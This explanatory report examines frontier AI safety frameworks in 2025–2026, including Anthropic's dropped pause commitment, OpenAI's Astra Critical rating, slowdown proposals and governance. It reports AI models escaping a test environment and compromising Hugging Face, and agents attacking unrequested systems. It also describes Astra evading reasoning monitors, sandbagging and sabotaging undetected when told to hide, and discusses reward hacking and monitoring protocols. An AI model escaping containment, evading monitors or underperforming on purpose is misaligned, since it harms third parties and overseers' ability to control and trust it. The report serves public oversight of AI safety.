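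Anthropic said it made the change because its tests had become ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could achieve the most demanding safeguards alone. All three reasons made a unilateral pause look more likely and less useful. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". That argument depends on whether having Anthropic at the frontier makes AI safer. The company is badly placed to judge this, and any of its rivals could make the same claim about itself.

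Some people hoped a pause would at least alert governments, but Karnofsky expected it to fail in the political conditions of early 2026. He thought it would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist, encourage its competitors, and probably help them raise money and recruit. He also thought the leading company is the most credible one to propose a joint slowdown, so a company that fell behind would have less influence over it. GovAI thought a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have led to action. It didn't expect the same reaction to a report that found the risk unacceptably high and then justified releasing the model anyway. Neither prediction has been fairly tested, because Anthropic never paused under the old policy.

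Anthropic could have kept its old text and used the escape clause when it had to. Karnofsky opposed this, partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for the safeguards that would make risks very low and another for those they could actually build. He also feared that using the clause would show other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, without alarming anyone. He preferred to admit early that the commitment was a mistake.

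GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the change but came to support it on balance. In its view, Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly, partly because it had already doubted that the company would ever pause. It still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and it worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

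### The people who relied on it

Habryka and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz were among those who objected that people had relied on the old commitment as a promise. An engineer might have joined Anthropic because it had said it would stop if it had to. Someone worried about the technology might have defended the company to friends or lawmakers for the same reason. Even if the 2026 policy is better, it doesn't undo the choices these people made in 2023.

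This objection is about what Anthropic let people believe, so it doesn't depend on the old policy having been wise, and Habryka himself thought that policy unworkable. Showing that a unilateral pause would do little good doesn't answer the objection either. GovAI also found that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, and understood why some people would now doubt the new commitments too.

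Other critics thought Anthropic's argument was too resigned. One said that broken commitments had been predictable, and that it was sadder to see Karnofsky, like Amodei, shirk responsibility over government regulation. GovAI argued more gently that if only strong regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for it, and thought the company's efforts were lagging. GovAI also listed promises the company could have made alone with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals in its roadmap.

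Karnofsky regretted that so few people wanted regulation he considered sufficient, but he was enthusiastic about the new policy. He thought it made clear to regulators that companies would not keep the risks low by themselves.

### Pressure on the verdict

Karnofsky described pressure to conclude that models lacked the next dangerous abilities, and this is the strongest practical argument for the change. He felt similar pressure to declare that the safeguards for the next level were on track.

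Risk Reports are supposed to relieve this pressure. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show in a report that it had met a standard. In a Risk Report, it only has to describe the risk, and it can go ahead even if the news is bad. That should make it easier to be honest, but it also makes bad news less useful, because the company doesn't have to respond in any particular way.

Events in November 2026 gave some support to the theory. Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it might have found much harder to say if meeting it had triggered a pause. But outside evidence had also become hard to ignore. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had just published its investigation of the company, and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that on her reading the threshold for dramatic acceleration had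 already been crossed. Securities law also punishes companies for misleading investors. These other pressures make it impossible to tell how much of the candor came from the new policy.

A developer could also reduce the pressure by letting someone else give the verdict. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only for extremely capable models whose reports contain significant redactions. Karnofsky thought the requirement should ideally start earlier. He explained that Anthropic had little experience with such reviews, and that suitable reviewers were scarce because many of its employees are friends with, or potential donors to, the groups that could do them.

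### Was the old text a binding promise?

The text of the old policy bound Anthropic only weakly. The company could always amend it, and after the 2024 revision the policy's escape clause covered something close to normal competition. Anthropic amended the policy before declaring that any model required safeguards the company lacked, so it never openly broke the commitment.

The policy was harder to change in practice. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and getting it adopted took a year of work. He rejected the idea that the company could revise the policy whenever it liked. A promise that takes a year to amend can still prevent a hasty decision in the week before a launch. Anthropic also could not quietly ignore the commitment, because it had to publish and defend a new text.

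Karnofsky had started on the revision a year before it appeared, which suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 did not prompt it. A critic could easily suspect otherwise, because the two came out in the same month and Anthropic had struggled to place the model below the old threshold for research. But when Karnofsky started, Anthropic's leaders already saw a fair chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, so the early start shows only that they expected the problem.

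Anthropic was probably bound to a procedure while letting many people believe it was bound to an outcome. The procedure worked as written. A company that wants the benefits of the stronger belief, such as easier recruiting and more trust from governments, should expect people to hold it to that belief as well as to the footnote.

Karnofsky thinks circumstances could plausibly arise in which he would favor a unilateral pause, and he has a private document about them. But those circumstances depend on things like the political mood and how persuasive the evidence is, and he has little confidence that anyone could turn them into a good rule in advance.

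### From pausing alone to slowing together

Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down less than seven months after dropping its commitment to pause. Tech Trenches describes an earlier pledge, from June 2026, that applied only if every rival did the same. The blogger called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The second table shows this outcome for a conditional promise.

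Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further in September. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and progress had accelerated since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that models had since become good subjects for study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

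Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

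The evaluators matter most to the argument about trust. In the first table, A pauses only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will pause, and an evaluator inside B could give A that assurance. OpenAI soon made the same commitment. By December, though, thezvi found in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, because both also wanted to protect their trade secrets.

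Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's gloomier picture of the leading companies, although they give up nothing by supporting a slowdown until it starts. The US and Chinese governments were less interested. President Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies did sign an accord, but it created no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

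A slowdown also tends to benefit whoever is in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Karnofsky's remark about the leader offering a draw is a more charitable description of the same fact. The leader's offer is the most credible because it seems to be giving up the most, though it would also benefit most if everyone stopped where they are.

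Anthropic took some steps alone in November, including postponing its next main training run to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that, according to Amodei, no safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers moved from improving model capabilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and more than a hundred other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

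Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one, and that the company's products had continued to appear on schedule. The objection is fair, but the blogger also noted that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in October, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk, and believed that some delay had occurred. The delay was a much smaller sacrifice than the old policy could have required, but Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its rivals.

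*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced these steps, still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. This is a unilateral commitment to stop, made nine months after the company removed an earlier one, but it has no threshold, test or deadline. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei was confident that Anthropic would notice the danger in time and then stop. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. An answer would show whether Anthropic objects to pausing in general or only to pausing alone.

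### A limit that everyone could measure

To slow down together, developers would need to agree on what to limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which developers already track during training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

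On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree not to go below a set loss until they can understand and monitor AI much better. They would name a concrete milestone for this in advance, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

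This is an if-then commitment with a shared threshold. It avoids some of the trouble developers have had with thresholds for dangerous abilities, because they don't have to predict what the next model will be able to do or agree on whether it could replace a virologist. But the shared threshold is much less closely tied to any particular danger.

OpenAI formally supported the idea on 30 November. It proposed evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and said its own pause that year had come at a "real competitive cost". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*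 quotes the argument that shared standards would avoid putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". The proposal didn't give a number for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well, which can make it far more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

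| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers would manipulate the measure once it became a limit. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developer wanted.

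Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had reached a similar conclusion two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They noted that a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity could stay high enough to comply with the limit. They still considered a perplexity limit harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and thought it would do some good as part of a larger set of rules.

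Kaplan preferred a combination of measures. Developers would test finished models on general benchmarks, test directly whether the models can evade monitoring, track how much AI is speeding up research, and wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. These measures cover more of the danger than a single number does, but they rely on the disputed tests and judgments that a single number was supposed to avoid.

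Anthropic has already adopted a weak form of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although work on safety and security is exempt. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic is willing to wait on its own.

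## What did developers do when their models reached the thresholds?

Developers had to act on their own frameworks well before they talked about slowing down together. Anthropic was the first to do so, in May 2025. For about a year, when a company expected a model to reach a threshold, it added safeguards and released the model. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might have reached a threshold for which it had never written the safeguards.

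### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that had reached this threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

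Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to launch with the older protections, but it had improved at tasks related to biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to put its next top model under stronger protections even if nobody had established that the model needed them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed the safeguards.

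Anthropic called the activation precautionary and kept the option of switching the safeguards off if further tests showed the model didn't need them. "Precautionary" is a little generous, since the policy required the safeguards if Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for them. But Anthropic chose to start early, which gave it time to try its defenses on an older model before it had to rely on them.

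The main safeguard for conversations was a set of real-time classifiers that can block an answer. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses and generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers target universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past a model's defenses. Biosecurity experts had advised that somebody making a weapon would need help repeatedly over a long period, so a trick that worked once would be of little use. Anthropic didn't try to hide isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so they were narrower than the threshold that triggered them.

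Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and access expires automatically. In the standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2 percent, counting "security-adjacent" roles. In the same month, while it was meeting the standard, Anthropic changed it to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders.

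The report did not estimate the overall burden of the safeguards. It described the extra computation for the classifiers as moderate and acknowledged that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic also judged for itself whether the defenses were good enough. Its policy called for defenses "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability, and Anthropic deliberately did not specify how many hours of attack they had to withstand.

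### OpenAI's first High ratings

In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and the company responded with stronger safeguards, more testing, advice from outside experts and extra security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer, as its first High model in biology. This too was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

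More than a year later, the biology rating was still a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra exceeded OpenAI's cutoff on three of them, but the company thought two of those three might be saturated. On one of the three, Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and exceeded the 80 percent cutoff only because OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90 percent. Counting refusals this way keeps OpenAI from underestimating a model that knows the answer and won't give it, but it also makes a model trained to refuse more often look more dangerous.

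GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, received the first High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026. In March, OpenAI extended its safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports. The safeguards combined training the model to refuse, classifiers, and later checks to detect and disrupt abuse. By September, Astra's system card no longer used either of the tests OpenAI had used to assess High ability in cybersecurity, because models had saturated them.

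### Alerts at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack. Google judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level itself, released it, and sped up its work on safeguards. Later that year Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer reasoning about each problem, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google released it too.

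A safety buffer is meant to alert a company while it still has time to prepare, which works only if the company can tell an alert from a crossed threshold. Google decides for itself which of the two has happened, and the decision matters because only reaching a CCL obliges it to write a safety case. Its alerts have also attracted much less attention than its rivals' announcements. Google DeepMind publishes its full test results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, so an outsider has to go through these model by model to find out which alerts were triggered.

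### Claude Mythos Preview, a danger without a threshold

Anthropic made its next big decision outside its framework. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and declined to offer it to the public. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the policy has no threshold for cyberattack that could have required it.

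Anthropic instead offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The program, Project Glasswing, began with large companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

The company still had to compare Mythos Preview with its existing thresholds. It kept safeguards against known biological weapons that were at least as strong as ASL-3. It found that the sabotage threshold applied to the model, as it did to some earlier models, and that the risk was very low but higher than before. It concluded, with less confidence than for any previous model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

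For new biological weapons, the policy's threshold then covered models that could "significantly help" teams with expert backing and moderate resources. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such teams more productive. It instead applied the meaning it had intended, which was help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and found that the model fell short. It said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but a company that can decide afterward what its own threshold meant can more easily conclude that a model hasn't crossed it.

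Anthropic may have been late in publishing a risk discussion that its policy required. When it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to discuss how the new model changed the report's analysis. It published that discussion for Mythos on 7 April, but some of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The policy doesn't define public deployment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that if a release to 40 vetted organizations counts, the earlier release to some of the world's largest technology companies should too.

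A second deadline gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant extra risks. Staff had been using the model since 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy did not specify when it had to do so. The post said that Anthropic had probably missed the first deadline and that it was unclear whether it had missed the second. It said neither mattered much for safety, except as evidence of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist.

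In the debate around *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one side took the footnote to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. The other side replied that the model posed a specific kind of danger that the policy wasn't written for. These views are compatible, because the policy didn't cover the danger that worried Anthropic most that spring, so the restriction depended on its leaders' judgment.

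Anthropic also improvised a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had held such a review. The review ended on the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which did not include this step. The company later found oversights in its own testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

Anthropic released a version to the public nine weeks after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling the model. The new model came in two forms: Fable 5, which blocks work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, which lifts some of those blocks for trusted partners. The US government then interrupted even the partners' access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos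 5.2* records that the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations only after the government approved.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that several models were involved, though Astra was not one of them. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) also mentions security incidents that summer involving systems from Anthropic and Meta.

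OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that escaped. According to Constantin's report, Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on wide internal use and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. After testing the case retrospectively, OpenAI believed that the incident would have been prevented by safeguards it already used for customers but had not applied to this model.

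The framework did little to close this gap. It tied safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal use, and a test does not clearly count as such use. OpenAI had also never rated any model Critical, the level that was supposed to trigger the strongest response, so the incident happened below that level.

The company immediately stopped work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

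### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it planned to release, had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

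OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The company encrypted and isolated the model more carefully and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

Eleven days later, OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also still had to move a significant number of Astra projects to more secure systems.

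In the new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small chunk of text) and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the apparent violation is serious, the responsible teams are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers, which is substantial for a company short of computing power.

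### Which part was the framework?

News reports disagreed about what caused the slowdown. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked it to the model that escaped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

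OpenAI's own accounts also differ in emphasis. Its August statement gave both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident in order to secure the systems it trains on. Taken together with the system card, these accounts allow a rough division:

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped research work that could run code or use the internet | The incident |
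| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Mainly the incident |
| Monitored all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the incident |
| Extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools | Astra's possible rating |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Astra's possible rating |
| Held its largest training run until 28 August | Both |
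| Restricted Astra's hacking abilities at release | Astra's rating |

The two-week pause, the best-known measure, is therefore the weakest evidence of the framework's effect. Any company whose models had just broken into somebody else's computers would have had strong reasons to stop and secure its systems, whatever it had promised in 2025. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence because Astra hadn't attacked anyone, and OpenAI limited it for what it could do, as a capability threshold should work.

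### How OpenAI confirmed the rating

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The company's most persuasive evidence came from long trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised without offering any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then found that the copy Astra had attacked lacked some of the public version's defenses, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a similar trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

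The quick tests were less useful. Astra scored 100 percent on a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that some of them had been in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use and attacked with a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model at the time, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

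Other results in the system card compare the same two models. The first two rows come from Irregular, an outside security firm.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| Long attacks with many steps (10 challenges) | 6 | 9 |
| Attacks on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems (22 challenges) | 1 | 10 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |

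Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. Both conditions for a Critical rating require well-defended targets, though only one requires attacks on "many" systems. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have made a plausible argument from those results. OpenAI gave more weight to its own trials and accepted the rating, whereas Anthropic had decided in April that a loosely worded threshold had not been reached. OpenAI's choice also had a commercial benefit, because calling a model the first of its kind advertises its power to customers.

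### Writing the standard, then meeting it

OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework did not specify them. The company had to write them in August, when it already had the model and was planning to launch it.

OpenAI decided to guard against two dangers: people using Astra to attack others, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the wording of the framework's standard for High models. When the framework appeared in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the phrase as so vague that it could be used for any level of danger, and sixteen months later OpenAI used it for the level above High.

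OpenAI never completely halted Astra's development. Work that met the new security rules continued, as did smaller training runs. It is arguable whether this broke the promise. OpenAI started specifying safeguards on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, and it declared them sufficient in the same statement that confirmed the rating. So officially, it never had a confirmed Critical model without safeguards it considered adequate.

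OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing an attack just to show that a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers could use those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to add defenders through its Daybreak Blue access program. The company also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. It warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

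In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the July incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and planted tempting targets in the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, went after those targets in 56 percent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

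The monitoring results were worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI had therefore made monitoring written reasoning a central safeguard for the model that was best at defeating it. The finding also makes low scores on other tests a little less reassuring, although it comes largely from cases in which OpenAI had told the model to hide.

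Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how Astra's training related to the test based on the incident, and to add that a lack of failures in tests doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Did the framework slow OpenAI down?

There is a good case that OpenAI followed its framework. In 2023 and 2025, it set out in writing what it would consider an extreme danger. When it suspected that it had built a model that dangerous, it told the public within a day and accepted delays and a large computing bill. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that "we always said we would take action"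 if abilities outpaced safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* noted that the threshold had been theoretical until then.

The less flattering account is that OpenAI wrote the missing standard itself, decided that it had met it, and released Astra two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after raising the alarm. Outsiders such as Irregular tested how dangerous the model was, but OpenAI decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions and that "neither is stopping". The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each danger reported to its head of safety.

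Anthropic's Mythos Preview had broadly similar skills, and Anthropic had no threshold for them, yet it waited nine weeks before offering the public a model of that class. Evidently, a company that is worried enough can hold a model back without a threshold. The clearest contribution of OpenAI's framework was the early warning. Without a published Critical level, OpenAI would have had no category to announce on 7 August, and outsiders would have had no definition to compare with the September test results.

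The framework's effect on timing is much harder to see. OpenAI's announcements don't give an original launch date for Astra, so the 27 days could be mostly delay or mostly the time it normally takes to finish a model. OpenAI built a good deal of new monitoring in that time, but probably couldn't learn how well it works against a model that can sometimes evade it.

### After Astra

OpenAI soon built on Astra, the model it had just restricted. On 22 September it added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to an appendix of Astra's system card. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI was by then routinely applying the framework's rules for Critical models, which had been unwritten less than two months earlier.

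Anthropic continued to sort customers by how much it trusted them. It offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest model in that line, to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. This closely resembles OpenAI's arrangement for Astra, although OpenAI adopted its arrangement because of a threshold and Anthropic did not.

The last crossing of 2026 came in November, when Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research. The company had told Axios in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It still postponed its next main training run in November, although its policy did not require it to.

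## What holds a developer to its framework?

OpenAI wrote the safeguard standard for Astra and decided that it had met that standard. Nobody outside the company had to agree. This is normal for a safety framework, because the developer writes the rules, applies them and can change them. A company that wants to ignore its own framework may still face resistance from employees who object, outsiders who check its work, or regulators who can fine it.

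### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic gives much of the everyday power over its policy to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions about training and releasing models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of breaches and interprets unclear passages in the policy. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a Risk Report justifies going ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after deciding, except when the decision depends heavily on marginal risk.

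In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and it now gets regular briefings. It has no veto over the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. But the Trust elects most of the board, so directors have some reason to listen to it.

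OpenAI's chief executive has more discretion. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which can't "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same process, so OpenAI can loosen it without a board vote in advance. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can overturn a decision.

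Google DeepMind also relies on internal bodies. The February 2025 version of its framework named several, including its AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response when a model triggered an alert.

### How staff can object

An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach can report it anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the employee can take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

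The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful when a rule is vague, since an employee may hesitate to accuse colleagues of breaking it.

OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about a possible violation. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

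Staff can only object to what they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who had regular clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing quickly. Two hundred is still a lot of readers for a document that two people approve, and any of those readers can point out a redaction that hides something important from the public.

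### Review from outside

The simplest outside check is publication, because anyone can compare a published promise with what the company does. But publication has depended on goodwill. The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, and by METR's count, six of the twenty signatories had published no safety framework.

Anthropic has designed a more demanding review for its Risk Reports. Outside experts receive a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment on it publicly. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They assess the company's reasoning and redactions, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

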